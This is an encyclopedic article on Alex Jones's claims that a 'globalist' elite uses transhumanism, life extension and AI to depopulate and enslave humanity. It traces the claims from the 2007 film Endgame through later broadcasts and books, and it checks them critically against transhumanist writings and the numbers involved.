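# Alex Jones on transhumanism as an elite plan for control and depopulation

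## Alex Jones, transhumanism and the "globalists"

Alex Jones (born 1974) is an American broadcaster from Austin, Texas, and one of the best-known conspiracy theorists in the United States. He founded the website Infowars, and for about three decades he has told his audience that a small elite, whom he calls "globalists", secretly runs the world. Since the 2000s he has said that they also intend to live forever, merge with machines, and enslave or kill almost everyone else. He says their creed is transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence.

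Jones explained the claim at length in his 2007 film *Endgame*. A November 2016 Texas Tribune profile gives a shorter version. According to Jones, the United Nations intends to release plagues that will kill 80 percent of the world's people. He says the elite will then herd the survivors into crowded cities and enslave them, and will face less competition for what he calls "life extension technologies" because fewer people will be alive.

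Jones's argument depends on linking transhumanism to the "globalists." Transhumanism is a real body of ideas whose advocates publish under their own names, while the idea that globalists are a single group with a single plan is Jones's own account of who holds power.

### From public-access television to Infowars

Jones, a dentist's son, moved to Austin as a teenager. He had read *None Dare Call It Conspiracy*, in which Gary Allen, a writer from the far-right John Birch Society, argued that bankers rather than elected officials control American politics. In 1993, Jones's last year of high school, the federal siege of a religious sect at Waco, Texas, ended in a fire that killed dozens of people. Jones took the siege as proof of what he had read.

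Jones started on Austin's public-access television, cable channels where local residents can make their own programmes. Most accounts say he began in 1993, but the Austin Chronicle, which profiled him when he was 24, put it at about 1995. By the time of the profile, in the summer of 1998, he also had a show on a commercial radio station, KJFK, every weeknight and for four hours on Saturdays. He told the paper that Republicans and Democrats were two sides of the same coin and that "they're all elitist filth if you ask me." He feared a coming one-world government, said that black helicopters had followed him home, and said he could prove that secret military teams were taking over local police departments. He would not talk about UFOs, which he called a diversion.

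That profile does not mention life extension or thinking machines. One article is weak evidence of what Jones believed, but it suggests that he was concerned with the elite first and the technology later.

KJFK's operations director told the Chronicle that Jones meant what he said: "It's not an act." The station nevertheless fired him, by most accounts in 1999, because he would not broaden his topics. ABC News' *What to know about Alex Jones' Texas court win* (2026) dates the firing to the mid-1990s, which looks too early because he was still on KJFK's schedule in 1998. After the firing, he broadcast from home over the internet. Infowars also dates from 1999 (Weber, 2026, *Alex Jones’ Infowars site has finally shut down*) and began largely as a mail-order outlet for his videos. Genesis Communications Network supplied his radio show to local stations around the country, about 100 in 2001 and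 129 in 2016.

The size of Jones's audience is much harder to establish, because the largest figures come from Jones himself. One 2010 estimate put it at around two million listeners a week. By 2016 he was claiming five million a day on radio alone, 80 million video views in a single month, and a bigger audience than Rush Limbaugh, then the leading conservative radio host. The Texas Tribune called his audience size difficult to confirm and noted that many of his stations were in small markets. Five million daily listeners across 129 stations would average nearly 39,000 per station, which seems high for a small market.

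Infowars' revenue is better documented. Associated Press' *The Onion debuts new parody of Alex Jones' Infowars* (2026) cites company figures of 10 million visitors a month and more than $50 million in yearly revenue at the site's peak. Court filings show that the Infowars store, which sold dietary supplements and survival gear, took in $165 million between September 2015 and the end of 2018. That is about $50 million a year, which makes the revenue figure, at least, believable. Sales don't show how many people watched Jones, or how many of them believed him.

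Jones had political reach. In December 2015 Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, gave him a half-hour interview and told him, "Your reputation is amazing." Hillary Clinton attacked Trump for the interview in a campaign speech in August 2016. Jones lost much of his distribution when Facebook, Apple, YouTube and Spotify removed his material in August 2018, but he stayed on the air.

### The show in late 2026

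Jones called the 2012 massacre at Sandy Hook Elementary School a hoax, and courts in Connecticut and Texas ordered him to pay more than a billion dollars for defaming relatives of those killed. ABC News reported that in August 2026 he still owed $1.25 billion in Connecticut and about $6 million in Texas, and that the families had collected none of it.

The judgments led to his bankruptcy in 2022 and eventually to his loss of Infowars. On 1 May 2026 an "Off Air" message replaced the site. Jones said that a court-appointed receiver in charge of his company's assets had told him and his staff to leave the studio. According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Infowars shuts down website ahead of pending hearing on Onion takeover*, it was unclear that day whether this was true. A few days later, KERA News' *Infowars is dead. Kind of. For now* (2026) reported that the site shut down because the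 receiver refused to keep paying the operating expenses.

Jones was streaming from another site, AlexJonesLive.com, the same day. That weekend he launched the Alex Jones Network. He says he does not own it and serves only as its news director.

It is still unsettled who will end up with the Infowars name. The satirical publication The Onion has been trying to acquire it since 2024. On 2 July 2026 it opened a parody Infowars on its own website without waiting for the courts. By September the Texas Supreme Court had declined to lift the orders that stop the receiver from taking over the site and leasing the brand to The Onion, according to Law360's *Texas Justices Reject Sandy Hook Families' Infowars Appeal*. Later that month Alex Jones Live announced in a press release, *ALEX JONES RETURNS TO FORMER INFOWARS STUDIO* (2026), that Jones was going back to the Austin studio he had left in the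 spring. The only evidence for the move is this statement from his own company.

Jones was still broadcasting in December. *Alex Jones Argues With AI, Which Promptly Hangs Up on Him* (Luciano, 2026) describes clips he posted on the 3rd of himself quarrelling with "Nora", an AI avatar from the Seattle company Nuance Labs. Jones told the avatar that it was "nothing but a program like a light on an anglerfish", bait for lonely men. He also called it a T-800, after the killer robot in the *Terminator* films, and the avatar ended the call.

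### What transhumanists say they want

The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. Huxley also supported eugenics, the discredited programme of trying to improve the human population by controlling who has children, and Jones emphasises that connection.

The organised movement is younger, dating from 1998, when the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+. Its standard definition of transhumanism includes "developing and making widely available technologies to eliminate aging" and to enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities, so general access is part of the definition. Bostrom was more explicit in his essay *Transhumanist Values*, where he argued that it would be worse if only a tiny elite had the chance to become "posthuman", his word for a being with capacities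 far beyond ours. He gave moral reasons, such as fairness and the relief of suffering, and also appealed to self-interest, since wider access improves each person's own chance of becoming posthuman.

None of this guarantees that the technology would reach everybody. New medicine is often expensive, and rich people can usually buy it first. This is a fair worry, and many critics of transhumanism share it with Jones. But unequal access is different from a plan to kill the people who would get the technology last, and the advocates call in print for the opposite of what he attributes to them.

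Four ideas recur in his broadcasts. One is life extension, which means living far beyond the present human lifespan by medical or technical means. The longest well-documented life so far lasted 122 years. Some researchers, most famously the British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, treat ageing as damage that builds up in cells and tissues and that doctors could in principle repair periodically. If the repairs improved quickly enough, each round would keep a patient alive until the next, better one. Nobody has yet shown that this works in people.

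Surgeons already implant electrodes in the brains of people with Parkinson's disease to reduce tremor. In January 2024 Elon Musk's company Neuralink put its first implant into a patient, a paralysed man who then learned to move a computer cursor by thinking. Transhumanists hope that healthy people will one day use such devices to improve their memory or exchange information directly with computers.

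Mind uploading would go further than implants by running a person's whole mind on a computer. Someone would scan a brain in enough detail to record its nerve cells and their connections, then use the scan to build a working model that a computer could run. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has roughly 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has about 86 billion, and turning a wiring map into a working mind would take further work. Philosophers also disagree about whether the upload would be the same person or a copy with that person's memories. If it were only a copy, uploading would not let the original person escape death. The term "human–machine merger" refers to joining human bodies or minds with computers, and covers both implants and uploading.

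The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and changes life beyond recognition. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term in 1993, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil developed the best-known version of the idea in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil argues that progress compounds because engineers use each generation of technology to build the next, whereas most people expect progress to be steady. Something that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years and about a million times larger after twenty. He used such trends to forecast machines with human-level intelligence by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, when he expects people to have merged with their machines.

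Kurzweil also argues that new devices start out expensive and work poorly, as mobile phones did, but that by the time they work well, almost anyone can afford them. Brain implants may not fall in price as phones did, but he still predicts that they will be in general use, and his forecast doesn't involve killing off part of the population.

### Who the "globalists" are

A globalist is ordinarily someone who favours international trade and institutions, but Jones uses the word for a small, coordinated elite that he says secretly directs world affairs. He says this elite is building an authoritarian world government, which he calls the New World Order. President George H. W. Bush used the same phrase in 1990 for the cooperation between states that he hoped would follow the Cold War, and parts of the American far right took it as an admission that such a government was planned.

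Jones's list of "globalists" has grown over the years. It first included international bankers, the United Nations and attendees of the Bilderberg meeting, a private conference held most years since 1954 for politicians, executives and academics from Europe and North America. He later added the heads of large technology companies and the World Economic Forum, which hosts an annual gathering of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. He has put the group's size at "a few thousand people".

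Jones is right that these meetings happen, that powerful people talk there, and that Bilderberg's discussions are off the record. But the organisations he names contain far more than a few thousand people, and the UN's 193 member states include bitter rivals. So he must mean some inner circle within them, but he gives no clear test for who belongs to it. He tends to apply the label according to his own politics. In 1998 he counted both American parties as part of the elite. After 2015 he presented Trump as the man fighting it, and on election night in 2016 he warned that the elite would try to assassinate Trump.

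Jones's account of the globalists' method changes less than his account of who they are. He says they create fear and then offer a loss of freedom as the cure. He has blamed elements of the US government for the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. He calls such events "false flags", meaning attacks staged so that someone other than the real culprits takes the blame. This makes the theory very hard for a believer to refute, because believers can treat both disasters and official denials as confirmation.

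### The charge of antisemitism

Some critics consider "globalist" a euphemism for "Jew", partly because Jones's story resembles *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*. That forgery, first published in Russia in 1903, purports to record Jewish leaders plotting to rule the world through banks, newspapers and manufactured crises. Jones's story has much the same outline but does not identify the plotters as Jews. The American Jewish Committee includes "globalist" in its glossary of antisemitic language.

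Jones denies it. In 1998, long before he was famous, he told the Austin Chronicle that racism in the wider "patriot movement" was disgusting, and mentioned that his girlfriend was Jewish and his adopted sister Korean. Many of his chief villains, including Hillary Clinton and Bill Gates, are not Jewish, which also counts in his favour.

In his best-known answer to the charge, a broadcast that the Texas Tribune quotes without a date, Jones complained that people call him antisemitic whenever he talks about "world government and corruption". He was speaking about the brothers Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff; Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician; and Ari Emanuel, a Hollywood agent. "The Emanuels are Jewish mafia," he said. He added, "It's not that Jews are bad", and then called the brothers "the head of the Jewish mafia in the United States".

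Jones could have accused the Emanuels of corruption without mentioning their religion. Instead, he made their Jewishness part of the accusation while denying that he does such things. His critics had accused him of much the same thing. His remarks aren't enough to conclude that he means Jews every time he says "globalists".

Listeners may not take the word as Jones intends it. Heidi Beirich of the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremist groups, called him a "gateway drug" for people who move on to harder movements such as neo-Nazism. Her example was Jerad and Amanda Miller, a married couple who killed two police officers and a civilian in Las Vegas in 2014. Based on their internet postings, she described them as "Alex Jones superfans". Jones told his audience that the killings were staged. One couple's case can't show how often listeners move on to harder movements.

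## The plan as set out in the film Endgame, 2007

Jones released the 139-minute film *Endgame: Blueprint for Global Enslavement* on 1 November 2007. He wrote, directed, produced and narrated it. It is his longest early statement of the plan he attributes to the globalists. Most of the film concerns bankers, conferences and treaties. The claim that the elite hope to live forever appears more in the advertising than in accounts of the film.

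The promotional summary on CineMaterial, a film-poster site, describes world government as only the first step. It says the New World Order will then "exterminate 80% of the world's population" and that the same plan will let the "elites" live forever through "advanced technology". The summary doesn't describe the technology or explain why the elite would have to kill anybody in order to live longer. Jones said in the 2016 Texas Tribune profile that fewer people would then be competing for life extension.

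Other short descriptions of the film mention the killing but not the immortality. Netflix's listing for *Endgame* describes the elite "exterminating 80 percent of the population and enslaving the rest". In his synopsis for the film database AllMovie, Nathan Southern also mentions enslavement and the murder of 80 percent, and he files the film under "Shockumentary".

### What 80 percent would mean

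About 6.7 billion people were alive in 2007. Killing 80 percent of them would mean 5.36 billion deaths and leave 1.34 billion people, roughly the population of China at the time. The world last had so few people in the second half of the nineteenth century. The massacre Jones describes would kill more than sixty times as many people as the Second World War, whose death toll is usually estimated at 70 to 85 million.

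Almost none of the survivors would belong to the elite. Jones has put the number of globalists at "a few thousand people". Even if there were 10,000 of them, each would have about 134,000 subjects.

### From the bankers to world government

The film opens in the near future, after the plan has succeeded. A world government rules, and about 80 percent of humanity is gone. The remaining people live in compact, prison-like cities, where artificially intelligent supercomputers record everything they do. Jones then goes back two centuries to explain how a hidden network could bring this about.

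*ENDGAME* (2007), an unsigned promotional synopsis that a blogger reposted that December, outlines the film's argument in order. Jones begins with banking families, who he says have paid for both sides of almost every war since 1800. He accuses the Rothschilds of taking over the British economy and later bankrolling every side in the First World War. In the usual version of the takeover story, Nathan Rothschild learned the result of the Battle of Waterloo early and made a fortune on the London stock market. An antisemitic French pamphlet spread that tale in 1846, and Nazi filmmakers retold it in 1940.

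Jones says the elite tried to create a controlling League of Nations after the First World War, but Congress blocked it. He says the frustrated elite then split into fascists and Fabian socialists. The Fabians were a British society that wanted to bring in socialism by gradual reform. In Jones's account, bankers again funded both sides in the Second World War, and this time they got the United Nations. He says the elite has since worked towards three great power blocs in small steps. He treats fascists and socialists as two branches of the same project, much as he had treated Republicans and Democrats in 1998.

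The film then turns to Bilderberg. Jones and his crew travelled to Ottawa to report on the group's 2006 meeting. Canadian border officials held and questioned them for nearly twelve hours, and Jones blames Bilderberg insiders for the detention. He also interviews Jim Tucker, who had followed the meetings for 27 years, and Daniel Estulin, who had followed them for 15.

In the same part of the film he argues that American officials commit an offence when they meet foreign power brokers without permission from the president or Congress. He presumably means the Logan Act of 1799, which is much narrower. It forbids private negotiation with foreign governments over their disputes with the United States. No court has ever convicted anyone under it.

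Jones then says the United States, Canada and Mexico are heading for a single union. As evidence, he cites the Security and Prosperity Partnership, an agreement the three governments launched in 2005 to coordinate matters such as border security and product standards. He stresses the phrase "evolution by stealth", which he presents as the partnership's real agenda. The governments dropped the partnership in 2009 without forming a union.

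Southern lists a "North American Transportation Control Grid" among the film's subjects. Texas was then planning the Trans-Texas Corridor, a vast network of toll roads, railways and pipelines that many ranchers opposed. Netflix's cast list includes Hank Gilbert, a Texas politician who opposed the plan, and Ron Paul, the Republican congressman who was running for president when the film came out. It also includes James Wolfensohn, a former president of the World Bank. He is unlikely to have volunteered for the film, so Jones probably used footage of him.

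### Eugenics and the culling

Near the end of the film, Jones says the elite has hijacked environmentalism. In his account, the globalists exaggerate the threat from nature so that they can control energy markets, hold back poorer economies and price out the middle classes. One of his experts is Michael Coffman, who had better credentials than most people in the film. According to the biography in *Dr. Michael Coffman on Alex Jones Tv* (2009), a blog post, Coffman had a doctorate in forest science and spent ten years teaching and researching forest ecology at Michigan Technological University. By the time of the post he ran a group called Sovereignty International. The post's title attributes to him the view that "It's All About Control Over The Entire Human Race", though his training in forestry gave him little expertise on that subject.

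The environmental argument leads into depopulation, the climax of the film. Jones says the eugenics movement never went away and only made itself more palatable to a sceptical public. According to the *ENDGAME* synopsis, it did so by promoting the idea that humans are a virus on the earth and must be culled to save it. The synopsis doesn't mention transhumanism there, although Huxley's support for eugenics would have given Jones an easy link.

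Jones's material for this part includes cartoons from a German film festival and bestselling books. The most substantial item is a talk by Eric Pianka, an ecologist at the University of Texas at Austin, whom the synopsis calls "Dr Death". In 2006 Pianka told a scientific meeting that a disease such as Ebola could one day kill 90 percent of humanity. Forrest Mims, an amateur scientist in the audience, accused him of wanting this to happen. Pianka replied that he was warning people about it.

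Jones's figure of 80 percent doesn't match the 90 percent in Pianka's talk. A disease that killed 90 percent of 6.7 billion people would leave 670 million alive, about half as many as in the film. If Jones took the talk as the elite's actual target, he should have given a higher figure.

Jones also spends a good deal of time on the Nazis, who are relevant to any history of eugenics because Germany's 1933 sterilisation law led to roughly 400,000 forced operations. The United States had such laws first, and American doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people under them. Jones is right that governments once carried out forced sterilisations and that respectable scientists supported them. His claim about the present, however, involves killing billions of people rather than sterilising hundreds of thousands.

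### How much of the film is about living forever

Endgame probably contains very little about transhumanism. The synopsis covers the film from the bankers to the culling without mentioning transhumanism, machines or immortality. It is an advertisement aimed at people who already liked Jones, so whoever wrote it had no reason to hide an exciting part of the story.

If Jones discusses transhumanism at any length in *Endgame*, he probably does so in the closing part. The best clue comes from Knowledge Fight (2018), a podcast in which Dan Friesen and Jordan Holmes critically examine Jones's output. They covered the film in five episodes, and their notes for the last one mention "an accidental exploration of San Francisco cyberpunk culture", alongside carbon taxes. Cyberpunk began in the 1980s as science fiction about people wired into computers, and in the San Francisco area it became a subculture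 whose magazines also covered brain implants and life extension.

In the 2007 material, the elite uses machines mostly to control the people it rules. In the opening scene, supercomputers monitor the survivors, but nobody merges with the machines. The elite has separate "advanced technology" to keep itself alive. Neither the advertising nor the synopsis mentions a singularity or copying minds into computers.

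A writer on TruthNews, a site that Jones promoted, argued that living for hundreds of years was inevitable "only for the wealthy elite", and that the big scientific institutions deliberately kept progress within narrow limits. He cited the frustration of campaigners who wanted more money for life-extension research.

One of the TruthNews writer's sources was Fight Aging!, a blog run by such a campaigner, who replied in a post titled *Enter the Conspiracy Theorists*. The blogger wrote that the field's pioneers had not reached the conclusion the article attributed to them, and that the TruthNews writer had started with that conclusion and then looked for support, partly to "tout a film project". The film may well have been *Endgame*.

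The campaigners did complain about funding, but a shortage of money is poor evidence for the TruthNews writer's conclusion. Rich people who meant to live for centuries would want the research to go faster and could pay for it themselves.

### On the air before the film

Much of *Endgame*, including its hidden elite and staged attacks, had long been familiar to Jones's listeners. The New Republic's *Truther Consequences* (2009) traces his radio career to a 1996 Austin show, "The Final Edition", where he promoted black-helicopter theories about President Bill Clinton. He has also said that the people behind the deadly federal sieges at Ruby Ridge, Idaho, and Waco were behind the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. He called the bombing "Clinton's Reichstag", after the 1933 fire in the German parliament that Hitler used as a pretext to seize emergency powers.

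Jones filmed a long interview with Aaron Russo, a Hollywood producer. According to View and Review's summary, Russo said that a member of the Rockefeller family had told him about the elite's plans before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The plans included staged terror attacks, foreign invasions and a police state that would track everybody with implantable microchips. Russo died in August 2007, so he gave the interview before *Endgame* came out. The story depends on his own account of a private conversation.

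Russo's chips are the closest thing to a human–machine merger in Jones's early material. In Russo's account, the elite implants them in ordinary people to track their movements. He does not suggest that the Rockefellers want implants of their own, as the later theory would require.

Jones's show also covered eugenics in June 2007, when Alan Watt, a Scottish-born conspiracy broadcaster living in Canada, came on to talk about elite breeding. At about the same time David de Rothschild, an environmentalist from the family Jones blames at the start of the film, called in to promote the Live Earth concerts of 7 July 2007 and his book on climate change. According to Knowledge Fight, Jones hardly let him discuss either, and instead put antisemitic conspiracy theories about the Rothschilds to him. The call brought together bankers and climate change, much as *Endgame* would.

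### Reception

A week before *Endgame* was released, Josh Rosenblatt described the film's claim that governments use eugenics as a form of control in an article for Jones's home-town paper, the Austin Chronicle. Glenn Erickson, who reviewed the disc for the website DVD Talk on 5 November 2007, called the film "so obnoxious and pernicious, it's scary" and thought its "wild and moronic conspiracy fantasy" had something for every malcontent and paranoid on the planet.

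Erickson's insult contains a useful observation, because a viewer could come to *Endgame* angry about banks, toll roads, carbon taxes or the United Nations and find that grievance tied to all the others. Jones's politics at the time were similarly broad. The New Republic placed his roots "very much on the far right", in an isolationist and anti-Wall Street tradition that had last flourished with the John Birch Society. *‘New World Order’ on Independent Film Channel*, a Los Angeles Times television review from May 2009, found his milieu harder to place, since its members distrusted both parties and sounded like 1960s leftists as often as like right-wing militiamen.

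The size of the film's audience is unknown. The Los Angeles Times review mentioned 116 five-star reviews on Amazon, which shows that Jones had keen fans. The film was on YouTube by January 2008, when Jeff Starr, in *Have You Seen Endgame?*, asked the readers of his web-design blog whether it was real. One of them, Rick Beckman, was "inclined to grant it some merit". The film fitted what he already expected from his reading of the Bible, which was a one-world government followed by a global religion.

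The most detailed criticism came more than ten years later, from Friesen. He found about 130 places where he thought Jones was lying or "playing with the truth", nearly one for every minute of film. His podcast is openly hostile and treats much of this as comedy, and his total counts lesser tricks along with outright falsehoods. But some of his complaints are easy to check, such as the complaint that Jones presents words as quotations when they are not. This fault is especially serious in Endgame because Jones's case depends so heavily on what members of the elite have supposedly admitted.

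## How the claim changed in later broadcasts and books

The advertising for *Endgame* emphasized the elite's immortality more than the film's argument did. Jones later talked about it on his show and blamed living transhumanists by name. His predicted outcome has hardly changed, with a few people living forever and almost everyone else ending up dead or enslaved. He has been much less consistent about who the villains are, how they will carry out the plan, and whether they will control their machines or lose to them.

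### Kurzweil's popularity as proof

Jones argued against transhumanism in a piece called "Transhumanism: The New Dark Age". It probably dates from 2014 or earlier, because *Transhumanism Has a Conspiracy Theory Problem*, by the transhumanist writer Zoltan Istvan, quotes it and mentions films from 2014 as recent.

According to Istvan, Jones starts his argument with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who predicted that the singularity would come in 2045. Kurzweil wants to live forever and to see thinking machines built, and many executives and celebrities admire him. Jones treats this as evidence of a rising technological elite that wants to enslave humanity under a global government. He says the proof is openly visible at public meetings and technology conferences.

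Kurzweil's popularity shows only that some rich people like his ideas. Jones uses eugenics to link that popularity to enslavement. In *Endgame*, he claimed that eugenicists wanted to cull humanity. In the later piece, he adds that they also created "all of our modern technologies", or had scientists they own do the work. He predicts a "future not needing us, phasing out humanity, all of this, a hellish future", and says the same people have been "poisoning us and dumbing us down" so that nobody can resist.

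The phrase "future not needing us" resembles the title of "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay that the computer scientist Bill Joy published in *Wired* in 2000. Joy feared that robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could drive people to extinction, and he wanted scientists to give up some of the research. If Jones had the essay in mind, he recast the danger Joy warned about as something elites were planning.

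By July 2011, Infowars had published an unsigned article about artificial intelligence. A forum user, Alchematron (2011), reposted the start of it in *Humanity vs. the Rise of the Machines*. The article's writer, who may not have been Jones, asked whether artificial intelligence was the greatest threat humanity faces and described a long-standing agenda of world government and "reducing the 'useless' population".

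### Syria and the "new species"

On his show of 10 September 2013, Jones moved from discussing a disarmament proposal to discussing human extinction. The day before, the Obama administration had signalled that it might hold off on striking Syria if the country put its chemical weapons under international control. The United States was considering strikes over a chemical attack that had killed more than 1,400 people, according to an American intelligence estimate.

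Jones had told Fox News on 7 September that the evidence pointed to Syria's rebels rather than its government. But he thought the inspections in the deal that avoided the strikes were a trick, Brian Powell reported in *Alex Jones Links Syrian Weapons Proposal To Human Extinction Plot* for the liberal watchdog Media Matters.

Jones said the United Nations wanted a precedent that would let it enter any country, call its weapons "WMDs" and dismantle its infrastructure. He said this had already happened in Iraq and Libya and would happen in Western countries too. "Everyone is going to be put back in the stone age to be controlled," he told his listeners. He said Obama, the globalists and the "robber barons" would fly around in "jetcopters", "like gods above us", and "get the life extension technologies". Beyond that, he predicted "the extinction of almost everybody" and "a new species" of humans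 merged with machines.

In Powell's article the new species replaces the dead, but the link between those last two phrases is Powell's wording, so it is unclear whether the globalists would become the new species or build it. The death tolls are also hard to reconcile. Killing 80 percent of people, as in *Endgame*, would leave more than a billion to enslave, but the extinction of almost everybody would leave the elite with few subjects.

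A new listener would have had trouble following Jones as he moved from weapons inspectors to extinction. Merel Breddels found in a 2021 Leiden University thesis, *The Endless Profitable Infowars*, that Jones explains his theories at length in his films but seems to assume radio listeners already know them. Breddels also describes his 2010 film *Police State 4*, which portrayed recent presidents, including Obama, as literal puppets of the people with real power. By 2013, Jones was saying that Obama would be one of the people in the jetcopters.

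### The devil and the computer

In a 2016 broadcast, Jones claimed that a nonhuman force was behind the elite's plan. The Week's *Alex Jones shares some interesting thoughts on Donald Trump, aliens, and Satan* quotes him as saying that the globalists are building a world "where normal human life is over" and manipulating Americans with an "algorithm of tyranny" that can "even predict the future". He blamed the devil ("It's the devil, okay?") and called the enemy "an alien force, not of this world, attacking humanity". He said he didn't know exactly what it was, only that "this is not human intelligence".

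Making the devil the villain also changes the motive. Bankers who want to live forever have an understandable, if monstrous, reason to want fewer rivals, but the devil doesn't need life extension and so lacks that reason. Jones could keep both ideas if Satan were exploiting the elite's greed, a reading many Christian listeners would find natural, but then the globalists would be dupes.

In a conversation with Mike Cernovich on 6 September 2017, Jones made the intelligence behind the plot sound more like a machine. Cernovich was a right-wing activist who had promoted "Pizzagate", the false story that leading Democrats ran a child-abuse ring. "The computer is already warring humans against each other with the race narrative," Jones said, according to Salon's *Alex Jones, Mike Cernovich warn of dangers of brain-eating robots* (2017). He said the computer was also bringing in "foreign stimuli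 like the Islamicists" to make the conflict worse. Cernovich predicted tiny AI robots that could enter a person's brain unnoticed, and Jones answered that the military had been doing something similar to its own troops for about 20 years, under cover of a vaccine.

Jones's wording is muddled, and by "the computer" he could mean the people who run it. If he means the computer itself, he is accusing it of what he usually accuses globalists of doing, which is setting people against each other in order to rule them. He doesn't mention globalists in the remarks that Salon quotes.

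Jones says the globalists plan the killing so that fewer people will compete for life extension. That motive also makes less sense if the machine is independent. A computer trying to take over humanity would have no obvious reason to spare the few thousand people who had helped it, so the globalists would be working towards their own replacement.

### Carbon taxes and Davos

On 8 July 2021, Jones released a segment titled "Report: Carbon Taxes to be Used to Force People Out of Their Physical Body". In *Endgame*, controls on energy were a way to price out the middle classes. The 2021 title suggests that a tax would price people out of having bodies, presumably by making physical life so expensive that they would have to move into a computer. Breddels cites the segment for Jones's advertising of discounts at the Infowars store.

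Mind uploading doesn't fit well with a plot to keep immortality from the masses. If the uploads worked, ordinary people would get the long life that the elite is supposedly hoarding. The threat makes more sense if an upload is only a copy of the person.

By this time Jones had a new chief villain, Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum. In 2020 Schwab launched the Great Reset, a programme for recovery from the Covid-19 pandemic. Jones took the name for his book *The Great Reset* (2022). Its catalogue description accuses global elites of waging war on humanity "under a trans-humanist, scientific dictatorship".

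Much of the book consists of passages from Schwab with Jones's translations, according to Current Affairs' *Alex Jones Wrote a Book and Somehow I Have Forced Myself* (2022). For example, Schwab wrote that new technologies would require "more agile forms of governance", and Jones asked whether this meant "a summary execution by firing squad without the benefit of a trial". Jones described the struggle as a war to "capture control of the human species". The reviewer thought this was absurd but shared some of his distrust of Davos, because the Forum's proposals could give large corporations more say over public decisions.

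Jones also spent a chapter of his book attacking Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian, as a promoter of the New World Order. Harari has written that technology might upgrade the rich and leave many other people economically useless, but he presents this as a danger.

Artificial intelligence in *The Great Reset* is mostly a tool of surveillance, as it was in *Endgame*. Jones asks readers to "imagine a world where your every movement is tracked" and where an AI analyses their opinions so that the authorities can punish them for wrong ones. AI has a larger role in his next book, *The Great Awakening* (2023), written with Kent Heckenlively. The publisher's description still refers to an elite bent on "controlling and depopulating the globe", but Shortform's *1-Page Book Summary of The Great Awakening* paraphrases Jones as warning of an AI "digital god" that will decide which people are no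 longer necessary. It draws on data from billions of people and could improve itself until it replaced humans completely.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two books, and it probably influenced the second. According to Shortform's paraphrase, Jones says the elite wants people to think chatbots are harmless while it collects their private data. In his account, the globalists are still building the system, but it makes the final choice about who lives. In 2013 Jones had expected the elite to live "like gods above us", but ten years later he gave that godlike role to a computer.

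Jones still claimed that the elite would force the merger of humans and machines on others. In September 2023 a video spread on Facebook with the claim that the Pentagon had announced a plan to implant Americans with "nanotech particles". PolitiFact's *No, CNN did not break news about a Pentagon 'plan to implant* (2023) traced the claim to Jones, who had used clips from a 2017 conference on the future of conflict. The Army had sponsored the conference, but the Pentagon had announced no such plan.

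### "I want the advanced life extension!"

Jones wants some of this technology for himself. In the 2016 broadcast where he blamed the devil, he said, "We need access to life-extension technologies", and called the lack of access a worse form of discrimination than racism. He said, "I want the advanced life extension!" and that he also wanted to go to space and see "inter-dimensional travel". He considered all this a promise from God and said he would not "sit here and let Satan steal it".

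Except for the references to Satan, this is close to what transhumanists ask for. Humanity+ wants anti-ageing technologies to be widely available, and Bostrom thought it would be worse if only an elite had them. Jones seems to differ mainly in believing that somebody is already keeping the treatments from everyone else.

Jones also makes money from people's wish to live longer. Breddels notes that Jones tells his audience to fear for their health, and that his store has stocked many of the products they would supposedly need for a long life.

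Jones is sometimes mild about people who want to live forever. He appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast in 2017, 2019 and 2020. In the first interview, he said that the elites were all about transcendence and living forever, but that some were good, some bad and some a mixture.

He made a similar concession on 16 May 2023, when he talked to Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. In the clip, which Media Matters published as *Alex Jones says Elon Musk "more and more is joining our team"* (2023), he names Harari, Kurzweil and Schwab and says that "closed life extension meetings" are held in big cities a couple of times a year. But he says that those who attend are "not bad people" and that most go "because they want to live forever". Jones says that Rogan and the actor William Shatner attend.

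Jones says these guests then help to sell the "transhumanist idea" of racing towards the singularity without worrying about the consequences. He imagines them reasoning that "those of us that are wealthy will basically live forever". In the clip, he gives no evidence for the meetings. Life-extension conferences do exist, but some, such as RAADfest in the United States, sell tickets to the public.

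Rogan's presence on the guest list is odd, since he had supplied a blurb for *The Great Reset* the year before. If he and Shatner can attend without being villains, wanting to live forever is not evidence that someone belongs to the plot. In "The New Dark Age", however, Jones had treated Kurzweil's popularity with the same sort of people as proof that the plot existed.

### Elon Musk, the ally with the brain implants

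Jones told Bannon that Elon Musk "more and more is joining our team" because Musk could see how dystopian the globalist future was. He approvingly quoted a warning he attributed to Musk about people who worship "AI Gods".

Musk is also one of the most prominent advocates of merging humans with machines. In *Elon Musk*, a 2018 Axios interview, he said that people risked ending up like mountain gorillas, confined to small corners of the world by a more intelligent species. He proposed merging with the machines, and said his company Neuralink had about 85 engineers working towards a sort of hard drive for the brain. He founded an AI company, xAI, in 2023.

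Jones's distinction between Musk and Kurzweil seems to depend more on politics than on technology. Musk presents merging with machines as a defence against AI, whereas Kurzweil looks forward to it, which is some reason to treat them differently. But an implant would work the same way whatever its maker's reasons, and if the elite could use Kurzweil's machines to control people, it could presumably use Musk's.

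Jones was still banned from Twitter when he said Musk was on his team, so he wasn't simply repaying a favour. Twitter had banned him in 2018, and Musk refused to let him back in November 2022, shortly after buying the company. Musk didn't restore the account until December 2023, after a poll of users, Fortune reported.

### Old friends and new villains, 2025–26

Jones still counted Musk as an ally in Tucker Carlson's interview *Alex Jones Warns of the Globalist Death Cult*. The interview dates from mid-October 2025, judging by the events they discuss. Jones said the choice was between resisting and becoming "absolute feudal slaves", and that Musk understood this. He told Carlson that anyone who reads the globalists' writings will find that "the future isn't human" and that they expect "AI gods that take over".

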